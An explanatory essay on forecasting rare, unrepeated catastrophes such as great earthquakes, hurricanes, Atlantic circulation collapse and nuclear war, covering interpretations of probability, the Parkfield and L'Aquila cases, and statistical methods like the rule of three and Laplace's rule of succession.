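# Forecasting rare, unrepeated catastrophes, and why resilience is often pursued instead

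## What is a rare, unrepeated catastrophe, and what does its probability mean?

A rare catastrophe is a disaster that happens so seldom, or differs so much from anything before it, that there are few or no similar cases to study. Examples include a magnitude 8 earthquake in California and a war between nuclear-armed states. Seismologists, epidemiologists, military planners and bank regulators need some idea of how likely such events are to decide how much to spend on guarding against them. They can't estimate the probability by counting past cases, as a car insurer does with crashes. Some try to forecast the events anyway, using sparse records, models and expert judgment. Others work on building systems that can withstand unforeseen shocks.

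Prediction and forecast mean different things in this field. For earthquakes, a prediction must specify the date and time, the location and the magnitude, according to *ShakeAlert* (2018), a U.S. Geological Survey (USGS) page about earthquake warning on the American West Coast. "A magnitude 7 earthquake will strike Oakland next Tuesday at noon" would qualify. According to the same page, no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake. A forecast is the probability that an event of a stated kind will happen within a stated period. In September 2026, USGS put the chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7 in the San Francisco Bay Area within 30 years at 74%, according to ABC News' *Odds of major earthquake striking San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). The seismologist Lucy Jones told reporters the same week that it could come tomorrow or in a hundred years, which does not contradict the forecast.

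A high probability over 30 years can correspond to a tiny probability on any given day. In ABC7 News' *Seismologist warns stress continues to build on Hayward Fault*, the seismologist Uhrhammer puts the chance of the "big one" at perhaps one in 40,000 on any given day. If that chance stayed the same for 30 years, or about 10,957 days, the chance of at least one such earthquake would be $1-(1-1/40{,}000)^{10{,}957}$, or about 24%. The 2026 USGS figure for the Hayward Fault and its northern neighbour, the Rodgers Creek Fault, is 34.3%, which works out at about one in 26,000 a day. Either daily probability is high enough to justify bolting a house to its foundation, but is not much help in deciding whether to sleep outdoors tonight.

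The regional figure was 70% in USGS's *Major Quake Likely to Strike Between 2000 and 2030* (1999), 62% in USGS's *Is a Powerful Quake Likely to Strike in the Next 30 Years?* (2003) and 72% in USGS's *Earthquake outlook for the San Francisco Bay region 2014–2043* (2016). The drop in 2003 followed new data and new theories of how earthquakes occur. The Inertia reported that the latest rise came about because no such earthquake has struck since 2014. Counting earthquakes alone would have lowered the estimate after a quiet decade, but USGS scientists raised it because, on their theory, stress builds on a fault until the fault slips. So even this forecast, one of the better-supported ones for any rare disaster, depends on a theory as well as on the record of past earthquakes.

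### From hurricanes to events with no precedent

Disasters range from those people see every year to those nobody has ever seen, and great earthquakes fall in between. Hurricanes are at the frequent end. About seven form in the Atlantic in an average year, so forecasters can calculate a base rate (how often events of a given kind have happened in the past) from hundreds of cases. The physics of hurricanes doesn't change from decade to decade, even if the climate does, and forecasters can test their theory again every season.

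The cause of great earthquakes is still stable, but there are few past cases to learn from. The scientists who developed California's 2014 earthquake model expected an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 somewhere in the state every 6.3 years, as KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported. They put the chance of one of magnitude 8 or more within 30 years at only 7%. The Hayward Fault last had a major earthquake in 1868. That earthquake is still informative because the plates are moving now much as they were then, but it is only a single case.

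With pandemics, the cause also changes from one event to the next. Since 1900 the world has had four influenza pandemics and then COVID-19, each caused by a different strain or virus, in a population with different medicine and travel habits. Barth and Schreft (2025) explain in *Black Swans and Financial Stability*, a Federal Reserve working paper, that physicists' knowledge of quantum mechanics accumulates because its laws never change. In what they call a complex adaptive system, the parts keep changing in response to one another, so knowledge of the system goes out of date while people are still acquiring it. They were writing about banks, but the description seems to fit a world of airlines, vaccines and mutating viruses. Pandemics also have a heavy tail, meaning that very large events are much more common than a bell curve implies and can cause most of the total harm. The 1918 influenza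 killed more people than the other three influenza pandemics together.

The only case of nuclear war is the American bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, which is a poor guide because only one country then had the bomb. A war between two nuclear powers would depend partly on decisions by people who watch each other and change their plans. Similarly, Nassim Nicholas Taleb (2010) argues in *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to *The Black Swan*, that if anyone in authority had taken the risk of the September 11, 2001 attacks seriously the day before, airliners would have had locked, bulletproof cockpit doors and the attacks would not have happened. Nobody can check theories of deterrence against a sample of nuclear wars.

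Harm from a new technology, such as a catastrophe from an advanced AI system, is the extreme case of an unrepeated event. An unrepeated event has happened once or never, so there is no series of similar cases to count. Nobody has a tested theory of such harm, and the technology changes from month to month. Specialists may disagree even about what could go wrong. Analysts call this deep uncertainty, which means that people do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or even the possible outcomes.

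### How a single event can have a probability

Philosophers have argued for a century about whether a probability means anything for an event with no series of similar cases. The answer determines whether "a 5% chance of nuclear war this decade" is a measurement or only someone's opinion.

On the frequency view, the probability of an outcome is the share of cases in which it occurs. The philosopher Alan Hájek points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) that this gives even a fair coin a probability of heads of 0 or 1 if it is tossed exactly once, and no probability of heads if it is never tossed. The mathematician Richard von Mises defined probability by infinite sequences of trials, and accepted that the phrase "probability of death", for one person, "has no meaning at all for us". On his definition, the probability of a war that can happen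 only once is also meaningless. Hájek objects that this rules out too much. Every real group of people is finite, so the phrase would have no meaning even for a billion people.

A frequentist can still assign a probability to a single event by placing it in a reference class, a set of past cases that the forecaster considers comparable. But the same event fits many such classes, which can give different probabilities. In Hájek's example, the chance of living to 80 differs between men, non-smokers and men who do not smoke. There are at least many men and non-smokers to count, whereas a rare catastrophe has few comparable cases.

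Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and Bruno de Finetti after him, instead treated probability as a person's degree of belief and measured it by the bets that person would accept. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if a major earthquake strikes the Bay Area in the next 30 years, and nothing otherwise. Someone equally willing to buy or sell the ticket for $74 has a 74% degree of belief that the earthquake will happen. Because this method doesn't require repeated events, it can also assign a probability to a single war.

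Personal probabilities still have to follow rules. Say a person gives a 30% chance that the region's next major earthquake will start on the Hayward Fault and 25% that it will start on the San Andreas, but only 45% that it will start on one or the other. An opponent sells this person a ticket on each fault, for $30 and $25, that pays $100 if the earthquake starts there. The opponent then buys from them, for $45, a ticket that pays $100 if it starts on either fault. The person loses $10 wherever the earthquake starts, because they owe the opponent $100 whenever one of their own tickets pays out. Philosophers call this a Dutch book. Ramsey thought it showed that the laws of probability are a kind of logic for partial belief.

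Obeying the laws of probability is a weak test of a person's beliefs, because someone can obey them all and still give a probability of 0.999 to an absurdity. Ramsey also wanted beliefs to match frequencies. He argued that if a person takes yellow toadstools to be unwholesome, their best degree of belief that any one yellow toadstool is unwholesome is the proportion that really are. This match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen is now called calibration. If a calibrated forecaster gives 20% to each of a hundred events, about twenty of them should happen.

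A catastrophe that happens only once has no frequency to compare its probability with. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, offers a partial solution. On Höltgen's definition, forecasts are calibrated if the probabilities given to a set of events add up to the number that occur, even if the events are unalike. Ten unrelated events at 10% each should yield about one. This helps forecasters of elections, wars and epidemics, each of which happens only once. But the sum doesn't show which events will occur, so Höltgen adds that it is useful only when the events matter equally. A nuclear war matters far more than the other events on such a list. In a set of its own, its only calibrated forecasts are 0 and 1, as with a single coin toss. Höltgen shows that sets of events with roughly equal stakes also work, but few events have stakes close to a catastrophe's.

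The price of a bet on the end of the world also doesn't measure anyone's belief in it, because nobody could enjoy the winnings. Hájek recalls that a man in Britain made such a bet during the solar eclipse of August 1999 and stood to win a million pounds. The usual fix is to define a person's probability by the odds they consider fair, whether or not they would ever place the bet.

### The objection that some uncertainty has no number

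In 1921 the economist Frank Knight used the word risk for chances that people can measure and uncertainty for those they cannot. Economists still call the second kind Knightian uncertainty. John Maynard Keynes held a similar view, writing in 1937 that there was no scientific basis for calculating any probability for a European war or for the price of copper twenty years ahead.

A follower of Ramsey can answer that people have to act anyway. A government that doesn't stockpile vaccines, for example, has in effect accepted a price for a bet on a pandemic. This is a good answer, but it assumes that each person has one fair price for a bet. Hájek points out that someone may be willing to buy a bet only at a low price and sell it only at a much higher one, or may refuse to bet at all. In such cases, a range represents the belief more accurately than a single figure.

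The behavior of insurers, who price uncertain events for a living, gives Knight some support. Barth and Schreft describe how insurers renegotiate cover for medical care and environmental damage every year because they find the long run too hard to estimate. They also describe insurers that have refused to cover satellite damage or school playground accidents, or charged prohibitive prices. Still, a refusal to sell may show only that a mistake would be expensive, not that no reasonable estimate exists.

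The principle of indifference says to treat all possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favor any of them. Keynes named the principle but criticized it. Its result depends on how we list the possibilities. For a new technology, listing "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" gives a catastrophe a 50% probability, while listing "catastrophe by accident", "catastrophe by misuse" and "no catastrophe" gives it a probability of two thirds.

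The most workable way to read a probability for an unrepeated catastrophe is as a degree of belief, which may be well or poorly supported. The 74% earthquake probability for the Bay Area is based on a long record of earthquakes and a well-tested theory of faults, while the same figure for an AI catastrophe would have neither kind of support.

### Black swans and grey swans

Taleb popularized the term "black swan" for disasters of this sort, and people now use it for almost any large, harmful event. Taleb's definition has three parts. The event lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility; it has an extreme impact; and afterwards people invent explanations that make it look predictable. Whether an event is a black swan also depends on the observer, so September 11 was one for the victims but not for the men who planned it.

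A grey swan is an event that people know is possible but think unlikely. Barth and Schreft draw the line slightly differently, by whether anyone knows the odds. Their grey swans are events that people can name but cannot assign a reliable probability, and their black swans are events that nobody had conceived of as possible. Once a black swan has happened, similar events become grey swans. They also object to the common use of "black swan" for a hundred-year storm, because calling it a hundred-year storm requires a roughly correct model of how often storms come.

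The labels are hard to apply. Some writers called COVID-19 a black swan and others a grey one, while Taleb called it a white swan, an event of great impact that was certain to happen eventually. Barth and Schreft class COVID-19 as black, the 2003 SARS outbreak as grey and the 2009 influenza pandemic as white. Their test relies on signs such as news coverage and new legislation, so it works only after the event and is of limited use in deciding what to prepare for.

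A forecast has to specify the kind of event it is about, so nobody can forecast a true black swan. Nuclear war, a severe pandemic and an AI catastrophe are all grey swans. People have argued about them for years, and forecasters can at least try to estimate their probability.

### Forecasting and resilience

When forecasters lack past cases to count, one of several substitutes is to model the causes. This introduces model error, the chance that the theory, model or calculation behind a probability is wrong. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the insurer AIG sold protection on mortgage securities, believing that house prices would not fall across the whole United States at once. Barth and Schreft argue that this wrong probability did more harm than having no market at all would have, because AIG took on a great deal of exposure that would not otherwise have existed.

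Forecasters can also use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities from specialists and combining them, or ask superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts in tournaments. Tournament organisers grade each probability with a scoring rule, a formula applied once the outcome is known. Planners who trust none of these probabilities often write scenarios instead, which are descriptions of how events could unfold, with or without a probability.

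Resilience is a system's capacity to withstand, adapt to and recover from a shock, whatever its cause. Targeted prevention, by contrast, aims at one named threat. Taleb's example of targeted prevention going wrong is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built along the route of the previous German invasion. Hitler's army went around them.

Earthquake specialists have partly shifted towards resilience. According to LibreTexts' *Reducing Our Expectations*, a textbook chapter, programme managers, even in Japan, cut back on prediction research because it had failed to predict earthquakes, and concentrated on earthquake engineering and on the faults themselves. The USGS scientist Mike Blanpied explains in Mental Floss' *Why Can't We Predict Earthquakes* that people in strong buildings will be safe whenever the ground shakes. Taleb applies the idea more broadly and would rather make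 plans robust to errors than improve predictions. Barth and Schreft reach a similar conclusion for banks because they think policies aimed at the last crisis are poorly suited to a new one.

The same textbook chapter notes, however, that building codes, land-use planning and insurance all depend on earthquake forecasts, so the engineers who gave up on prediction still use probabilities. Das (2025), in *How ‘resilience’ became global finance’s mirage of strength*, complains that financial authorities have stopped promising to prevent crises and now promise to survive them, without ever defining resilience in operational terms.

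A person could accept that specific catastrophes are hard to forecast and still reject the claim that this difficulty is a reason to favour resilience.

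## Why can some disasters be predicted and others not?

How well scientists can predict a disaster depends mostly on four things: how well they understand the mechanism, whether they can observe the state of the system beforehand, how slowly the event builds up, and how many past cases they can test their methods on. All four make hurricanes easier to predict than earthquakes. Seismologists understand earthquakes only in outline, and they can't measure the stress kilometers down along the whole length of a fault. The rupture takes seconds or minutes, and a given fault may have one large earthquake in a century.

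### Storm tracks and Hurricane Otis

Large-scale winds steer a hurricane, and satellites, aircraft and weather stations measure those winds days before the storm reaches land. The U.S. National Hurricane Center issues a forecast for each storm every six hours and, after the season, compares each one with what the storm did. The center issued 240 forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025, well below its usual number (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026, *Forecast Verification Report*).

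All this practice has made forecasts of a storm's position more accurate. The National Hurricane Center's *Average NHC Atlantic Track Forecast Errors* gives the average error of a three-day forecast as 245.5 nautical miles (455 km) in the 1990s and 89.8 (166 km) in 2020–24. Four-day forecasts are now better than two-day forecasts were in the 1990s.

Forecast errors might also shrink because the storms became easier to predict. To check, the center compares its forecasts with those of a simple model that uses only the behavior of past storms and the current storm's recent movement. If this baseline has an average error $e_b$ and the official forecast has an average error $e_f$, the forecast's skill is $100 \times (e_b - e_f)/e_b$. In 2025 the official two-day track forecasts had a skill of 72%, meaning their average error was 72% smaller than the baseline's. Nobody can calculate skill this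 way for an event that has happened only once.

Forecasts of a storm's strength are harder. On the morning of 24 October 2023, Otis was a tropical storm off southern Mexico with winds of 55 knots. Twenty-one hours later its winds had reached 145 knots (about 270 km/h). It struck Acapulco as a category 5 hurricane, the highest category, and killed at least 52 people. *Hurricane Otis* (Reinhart and Reinhart, 2024), the official report on the storm, found that neither the forecasters nor their models had predicted this strengthening. The forecasters' two-day forecasts of its wind speed were wrong by 51.7 knots on average, compared with 12.8 knots in the previous five years.

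Forecasters first flagged the disturbance that became Hurricane Otis 180 hours before it was a tropical depression. But a hurricane's strength depends on what happens in its core, and Otis was small and far from most instruments. Some global models predicted that the storm would fall apart because they overestimated the crosswinds at altitude. Otis was less than 12 hours from land when an aircraft flew into it and showed that every model was wrong. Mexico had issued a hurricane warning by then, but for a much weaker hurricane. In Axios' *How Hurricane Otis shocked forecasters in a "nightmare scenario"* (2023), Mike Brennan, the director of the National Hurricane Center, said that forecasters had expected a hurricane, but that there is "a big difference" between that and a category 4 or 5.

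Hurricane forecasters do get repeated attempts, though. The Atlantic had many cases of rapid intensification in 2025, and the official forecasts predicted more of them than the models did. NOAA, the National Hurricane Center's parent agency, described the lead time for Hurricane Melissa, which devastated Jamaica that October, as exceptional.

### The Parkfield prediction

Seismologists tried to get the same advantage by finding a place where earthquakes repeat. Parkfield is a tiny town on the San Andreas Fault in central California. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, on average about 22 years apart. Bakun and Lindh (1985), in *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, pointed out that these earthquakes also resembled one another. In both 1934 and 1966, a foreshock of magnitude 5.1 came 17 minutes before the main shock,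 and the main shocks started at the same spot and ran along the fault in the same direction. Bakun and Lindh concluded that one patch of the fault was failing repeatedly in the same way, producing what seismologists call characteristic earthquakes.

In their model, plate motion loads the patch at a constant 2.8 cm a year, and each earthquake releases about 60 cm of slip, which takes about 21 years to build up. The patch has to fail once the stress reaches the strength of the fault, so the model allows no late earthquakes.

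The 1934 earthquake came about ten years too early to fit the pattern. Bakun and Lindh suggested that a strong foreshock had set it off before the stress reached its limit. They pointed out that the 44 years from 1922 to 1966 were twice the average interval, as if the 1934 earthquake had not disturbed the schedule. They left 1934 out and fitted a straight line to the other five dates. The line put the next earthquake in January 1988, with a 95% range of 5.2 years on either side, so they expected it before 1993.

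The National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council, which advises the U.S. government, approved the Parkfield prediction. It had never approved one before, according to *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment*, a USGS publication. Scientists then filled the area with instruments, hoping to detect a precursor, a signal that reliably comes before an earthquake. They measured distances across the fault with lasers several times a week, to about a millimeter, and sank strain gauges into boreholes. They had some reason to hope, because an irrigation pipeline crossing the fault had broken about nine hours before the 1966 earthquake.

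The window closed without an earthquake. One of magnitude 6.0 came on 28 September 2004, more than eleven years late. It was the best-recorded earthquake in history at the time, but the instruments picked up no obvious precursor.

Seismologists disagreed about how successful the 1985 Parkfield prediction was. According to *Comparison with the forecast*, a page from California's seismic network (CISN), the 2004 earthquake fulfilled some elements of the forecast but not all. Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, called the prediction unsuccessful because the earthquake was late and differed in character from the one Bakun and Lindh had described. They added that an earthquake fitting the general description was reasonably likely to happen by chance.

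The six Parkfield earthquakes are too few to support a precise forecast. The five intervals between them were 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years. If we keep all five and assume the next interval comes from the same bell curve, the 95% range for the next earthquake runs from about 1966 to 2010. That range includes 2004, but it is too wide to be useful. Bakun and Lindh got a usable window only by treating one of the six earthquakes as an exception. Their explanation for it was plausible, but they devised it after seeing the exception and had no other Parkfield earthquakes to test it on.

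### The argument that earthquakes cannot be predicted

In 1997, after the Parkfield window had closed, Geller, Jackson and colleagues argued in *Earthquakes Cannot Be Predicted* that seismologists should stop looking for precursors. Their argument was partly about physics. Small earthquakes vastly outnumber large ones, and the numbers follow the same mathematical pattern across almost the whole range of sizes. This suggests that a large earthquake is a small one that did not stop. On this view the crust is always close to failure, a condition physicists call self-organized criticality, and whether a rupture grows depends on countless fine details of the rock across a large volume. There would then be no special state to detect before a large earthquake.

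They also pointed out that researchers had claimed thousands of precursors, from radio signals to odd animal behavior, but generally only after the earthquake. One group of prediction researchers set criteria for a valid precursor and invited nominations. None of the 31 it received fully met the criteria.

Supporters of prediction usually cited the 1975 earthquake at Haicheng in China, where officials reportedly evacuated people in time. Geller and colleagues noted that early accounts reported very few deaths, but an official Chinese publication later gave a toll of 1,328. They also noted that a swarm of small earthquakes, many strong enough to feel, shook Haicheng for more than a day beforehand and may have sent people outdoors without any prediction. The next year, an unpredicted earthquake at Tangshan killed at least 240,000 people.

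In *Cannot earthquakes be predicted?* (1997), an exchange in *Science*, critics of Geller and colleagues argued that researchers should keep studying the processes that lead rock to fail and keep testing prediction claims statistically. Geller's group replied that it makes no practical difference whether prediction is impossible or only "fiendishly difficult", since each failed attempt should lower the probability we give the next one of succeeding.

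The physical argument seems weaker than the argument from the record. The pattern of sizes describes earthquakes as a group, and it doesn't rule out a detectable warning phase before some large ones. The argument from the record is strong, and the 2004 Parkfield earthquake strengthened it, because by then nobody could blame a lack of instruments. Geller and colleagues still supported statistical estimates over 30 to 100 years, like the USGS figures for the Bay Area.

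### The L'Aquila trial and published probabilities

In early 2009 a swarm of small earthquakes shook the Italian town of L'Aquila. After one reached magnitude 4.1 on 30 March, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department called a meeting of its expert risk committee for the next day. According to Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed*, the experts reportedly concluded that the swarm did not raise the risk of a major earthquake and that no action was needed. On 6 April an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed more than 300 people.

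In October 2012 a court convicted seven men of manslaughter over the L'Aquila earthquake and sentenced each to six years in prison. According to Eos, a magazine of Earth and space science, prosecutors accused them of assessing the risk badly and falsely reassuring the public, and tied this to 29 of the deaths. People often describe the men instead as scientists on trial for failing to predict an earthquake, as Mackinnon (2014) did in a news report on their appeal. In November 2014, appeal judges cleared six of the seven. They upheld part of the case against Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, who had made the reassuring public statements, and cut his sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's Supreme Court confirmed the six acquittals on 20 November 2015, according to *Verdict of the Supreme Court*, a page from INGV, the country's geophysics institute. It let the seventh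 conviction stand, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015).

Lucy Jones agreed with the appeal court's ruling but warned seismologists against treating it as a vindication. She told Physics World that a technically correct statement "is not a good prediction" if people cannot use it properly.

After the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, the Italian government asked an international commission what scientists could usefully tell the public. The commission reported in *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011) that no precursor had yet led to a successful method of short-term prediction. But earthquakes cluster, so a recent one raises the chance of another nearby. The commission advised governments to calculate these changing probabilities and publish them regularly.

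The calculation starts from a pattern that the Japanese seismologist Fusakichi Omori described in 1894. The number of aftershocks a day, $t$ days after an earthquake, is roughly

$$N(t) = \frac{k}{(t+c)^p}$$

where $k$ depends on the earthquake, $c$ is a few seconds or minutes, and $p$ is usually about 1. So ten days after an earthquake the rate is about a tenth of what it was after one day. Aftershocks can be larger than the earthquake that set them off. Between 1980 and 2019, more than 10% of the world's earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more had a larger one follow within 60 days and 100 km, as Mizrahi, Dallo and colleagues, in *Developing, Testing, and Communicating Earthquake Forecasts*, point out. In 2016 an earthquake of magnitude 6.5 at Kumamoto in Japan turned out to be the prelude to one of 7.3, which came 28 hours later. Japan's official aftershock forecasts had ignored that possibility,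 and the weather agency stopped issuing them for the first week after a large earthquake.

The main difficulty with earthquake forecasts is that the probabilities are small. Jordan and colleagues found that they can rise by orders of magnitude during a swarm and still stay below 1% a day. If a mayor evacuated a town whenever a well-calibrated forecast reached 1%, about 99 of every 100 evacuations would be followed by no large earthquake that day. They therefore recommended that governments weigh costs and benefits in advance and decide what probability justifies each action. Telling people in old stone houses to sleep elsewhere for a night costs much less than evacuating a town, so it makes sense at a lower probability.

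By 2024 few countries had followed the advice. The USGS had issued aftershock forecasts for California since 1989 and for the whole United States since 2018, and New Zealand had published forecasts since a magnitude 7.1 earthquake in 2010. Italy had produced weekly forecasts since 2013, but Mizrahi and colleagues found that only authorized staff and, more recently, regional governments could see them, so the people of L'Aquila still had no access to the probabilities for their town.

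### New claims of precursors since 2023

In 2023 two French geophysicists, Quentin Bletery and Jean-Mathieu Nocquet, reported an apparent precursor to large earthquakes. They collected GPS records from 3,026 stations for the 48 hours before 90 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more. For each station they calculated how the ground would move if the fault had already begun to slip slowly, measured how well the recorded movement matched, and added up the results. The total rose slightly in about the last two hours before the earthquakes.

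Two other geologists, Kyle Bradley and Judith Hubbard, repeated the analysis. When they removed the noise shared by all the stations in a network, the two-hour signal disappeared, as Temblor's *Do earthquakes produce signals before they rupture?* reported. Bletery and Nocquet (2024), in *Do large earthquakes start with a precursory phase of slow slip?*, confirmed this but argued that the filter might also remove a real signal. In their test, it removed an artificial signal they had added to real noise, though they conceded that the result depended on which stretch of noise they used and that the filter generally made the artificial signal easier to see. They put the likelihood that shared noise had produced the original signal at well below 1%. The question is open, but shared noise is the simpler explanation, and the signal weakened strongly when Bletery and Nocquet left out just three of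 the 90 earthquakes.

Even if such a signal is real, it would not make a warning possible. Bletery and Nocquet needed data from dozens of earthquakes to detect it, and wrote that detecting it before any single earthquake seems out of reach.

A more recent claim concerns the b-value, which measures how common small earthquakes are relative to large ones. In laboratory experiments it falls as stress rises. *Spatiotemporal Analysis for Frequency-Magnitude Distribution of Earthquakes Across Mainland China* (2026) reports significant drops before several major Chinese earthquakes, including the one at Tangshan. The researchers found these drops in old records, knowing when each earthquake had happened, and they say that such retrospective cases do not establish forecasting skill. A fair test would also count the times when the b-value dropped and no earthquake followed.

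Others have hoped that neural networks would find patterns that seismologists had missed. The standard model for comparison is ETAS (epidemic-type aftershock sequence), in which earthquakes occur at a constant background rate and each one temporarily raises the chance of others nearby. Stockman, Lawson and Werner (2024), in *EarthquakeNPP*, tested five neural models against ETAS on Californian earthquakes from 1971 to 2021, and none did better. Earlier studies had reported promising results, but their tests were flawed. They mixed training and test periods, so a model could learn about a test earthquake from aftershocks in its training data. They also dropped the months around Japan's magnitude 9.0 earthquake of 2011 as "outliers", so the models were not tested on the event that people in Japan would most have wanted forecast. *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence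 forecasting* (2026) acknowledges that purely neural models do not consistently beat ETAS and proposes building the known laws of earthquakes into the networks.

### Dating a collapse of the Atlantic circulation

Some disasters build up over decades, which should make them easier to predict. The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation is a system of currents that carries warm surface water north, where the water cools, sinks and returns south at depth. Its collapse would make northern Europe much colder and shift tropical rains, but it has not collapsed since people began to measure the ocean.

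Mathematicians can look for warning signs even when there are no past cases. When a ball sits in a bowl that is slowly getting shallower, it takes longer to roll back after each push. It therefore wanders further from the center, and its position at one moment is more like its position the moment before. A system nearing a tipping point should likewise show rising variance and rising autocorrelation (the correlation between successive values).

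In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023), Peter Ditlevsen and Susanne Ditlevsen looked for both signs. Continuous measurements of the current go back only to 2004, so they used sea surface temperatures in the subpolar North Atlantic since 1870 as a stand-in, and found that both signs were rising. They assumed that the system was moving steadily toward its tipping point, extended the trend, and estimated that the circulation would collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95% range from 2025 to 2095.

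Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues (2024) replied in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data*. They repeated this kind of calculation with other reasonable assumptions, temperature records and stand-ins for the current, and got dates from 2050 to 8065. The Ditlevsens' 70-year range covered only the uncertainty within their own model, so it left out most of what could be wrong. This is model error again, and it's hard to see what could reduce it quickly, since reanalysis can't add measurements from before 2004.

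Later researchers relied more on physics. René van Westen and colleagues (2024) made the circulation collapse in a detailed climate model by slowly adding fresh water, and found a warning sign in how much fresh water the current carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic. Observations of this measure suggest that the real ocean is heading towards tipping, but the researchers gave no date. They also tested the statistical warning signs on their simulated collapse and found that the results depended heavily on which years they examined. Jonathan Baker and colleagues (2025) simulated extreme warming or extreme additions of fresh water in 34 climate models. The circulation weakened but did not stop, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept pulling deep water to the surface. On this evidence, a government can reasonably treat a collapse as a serious risk, but cannot reasonably plan for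 it to happen in a particular year.

### When people react to the forecast

Companies, central banks and armies respond to forecasts, whereas a storm does not change course when forecasters publish its track. If economists convince a central bank that a recession is coming, the bank may cut interest rates and prevent it, making the forecast look wrong. If the forecast instead alarms businesses, they may stop investing and cause the recession.

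Recessions happen often enough for researchers to measure how well forecasters predict them. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (Zidong An, João Tovar Jalles and Prakash Loungani, 2018) compared forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. The average private-sector forecast made in April of the previous year predicted only five of the 153 recessions. Forecasters usually cut their estimates as a recession approached, but they misjudged its depth by a wide margin until the recession year was almost over. Official forecasters did no better than private ones.

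Successful prevention can't explain much of this, because the study counted recessions that did happen. An and colleagues attributed the misses partly to forecasters' reluctance to absorb news, good or bad, since forecasters also missed strong booms. So a long record of past cases is not enough by itself. Economists have hundreds of recessions to study, but the causes change from one to the next, and official figures show the state of the economy only weeks or months late.

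Russia's invasion of Ukraine was a single event that forecasters followed as it approached. Metaculus is a website that combines people's probabilities for future events. On 11 December 2021, with Russian troops massing near the border, it opened a question on whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The combined probability was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January 2022 and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February.

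Thirteen days before the invasion, the forecast gave a useful warning, while some commentators were still writing that Russia would not attack. Ten weeks before, it had given an invasion about a one-in-three chance. That was not an error, but one war cannot show whether the forecast was well calibrated. A government that needed a year to stockpile ammunition or find other sources of gas would have had to start long before the forecasting question existed.

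The forecasters could raise their estimates because Russia's preparations had become visible. Satellites photographed the troops, and American officials published intelligence about Russian plans, partly in the hope of deterring an attack. If deterrence had worked, the 70% estimate would have looked like a false alarm.

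## What can the past say about an event that has happened once or never?

Suppose a disaster strikes in 2% of years and nobody knows this figure. A perfect record of the past century would contain two disasters on average. But there is a 13% chance that it would contain none, which would make the disaster look impossible, and a 5% chance that it would contain five or more, which would make the disaster look at least two and a half times as common as it is.

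Statisticians measure this problem with the standard error, the typical gap between an estimate and the true value. If an event has probability $p$ each year and a researcher counts how often it happened in $T$ years, the standard error of the observed frequency is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{T}}$$

Lo and Mueller (2010) calculate in *WARNING*, a paper on the limits of mathematical finance, that if an event's true annual rate is 2%, an estimate from 100 years of data has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, or 70% of the rate itself. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of years. A thousand years of data would bring it down to 0.44 points, and bringing it down to 0.2 would take 4,900 years, roughly as long as people have been writing.

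An event can be rare and still predictable. Only 49 solar eclipses of one unusual type fall in the 10,000 years between 4000 BCE and 6000 CE, but astronomers can predict them with great accuracy because they have a theory of how the Moon moves and don't need to count past eclipses. Lo and Mueller use this example to argue that the difficulty in forecasting rare events lies in relying on statistics alone.

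### Eighty-one years without a nuclear attack

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, so the observed frequency for the 81 years from 1946 to 2026 is zero. The formula above then gives a standard error of zero too, as if the record proved that nuclear war cannot happen. Statisticians have better methods for such records. The simplest ones assume that the chance is the same every year and that one year does not affect the next.

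One method, the rule of three, gives an upper limit. If the chance of nuclear use is $p$ a year, the chance of 81 quiet years in a row is $(1-p)^{81}$. The higher the rate, the less likely such a record becomes. The limit is the rate at which its probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{81} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/81} \approx 3.6\%$$

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small $p$ the logarithm of $1-p$ is close to $-p$, so the limit for a record of $n$ quiet years is about $3/n$. Here that is 3/81, or 3.7%. The record is compatible with every lower rate, including 3.6% a year, which would make nuclear use within the next century more than 97% likely.

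Informal estimates often confuse a limit of this kind with a best guess. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), a blogger's account of the book *Superforecasting*, describes how a good forecaster might start estimating the chance of another Korean war. About 50 years have passed without one, so the chance per decade "shouldn't be more than about 20%". But if the true chance were 45% per decade, five decades without a war would still happen one time in twenty. The 20% figure is a reasonable starting guess, but the upper limit given by the rule of three is more than twice as high.

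To get a single estimate we need a prior, which is a set of beliefs about the rate before looking at the record. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After $n$ quiet years, Bayes' rule multiplies this flat prior by $(1-p)^n$, the chance of such a record if the rate is $p$. The average rate is then

$$\frac{\int_0^1 p(1-p)^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp} = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

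This is Laplace's rule of succession for a record with no events. For 81 years it gives 1/83, or 1.2% a year.

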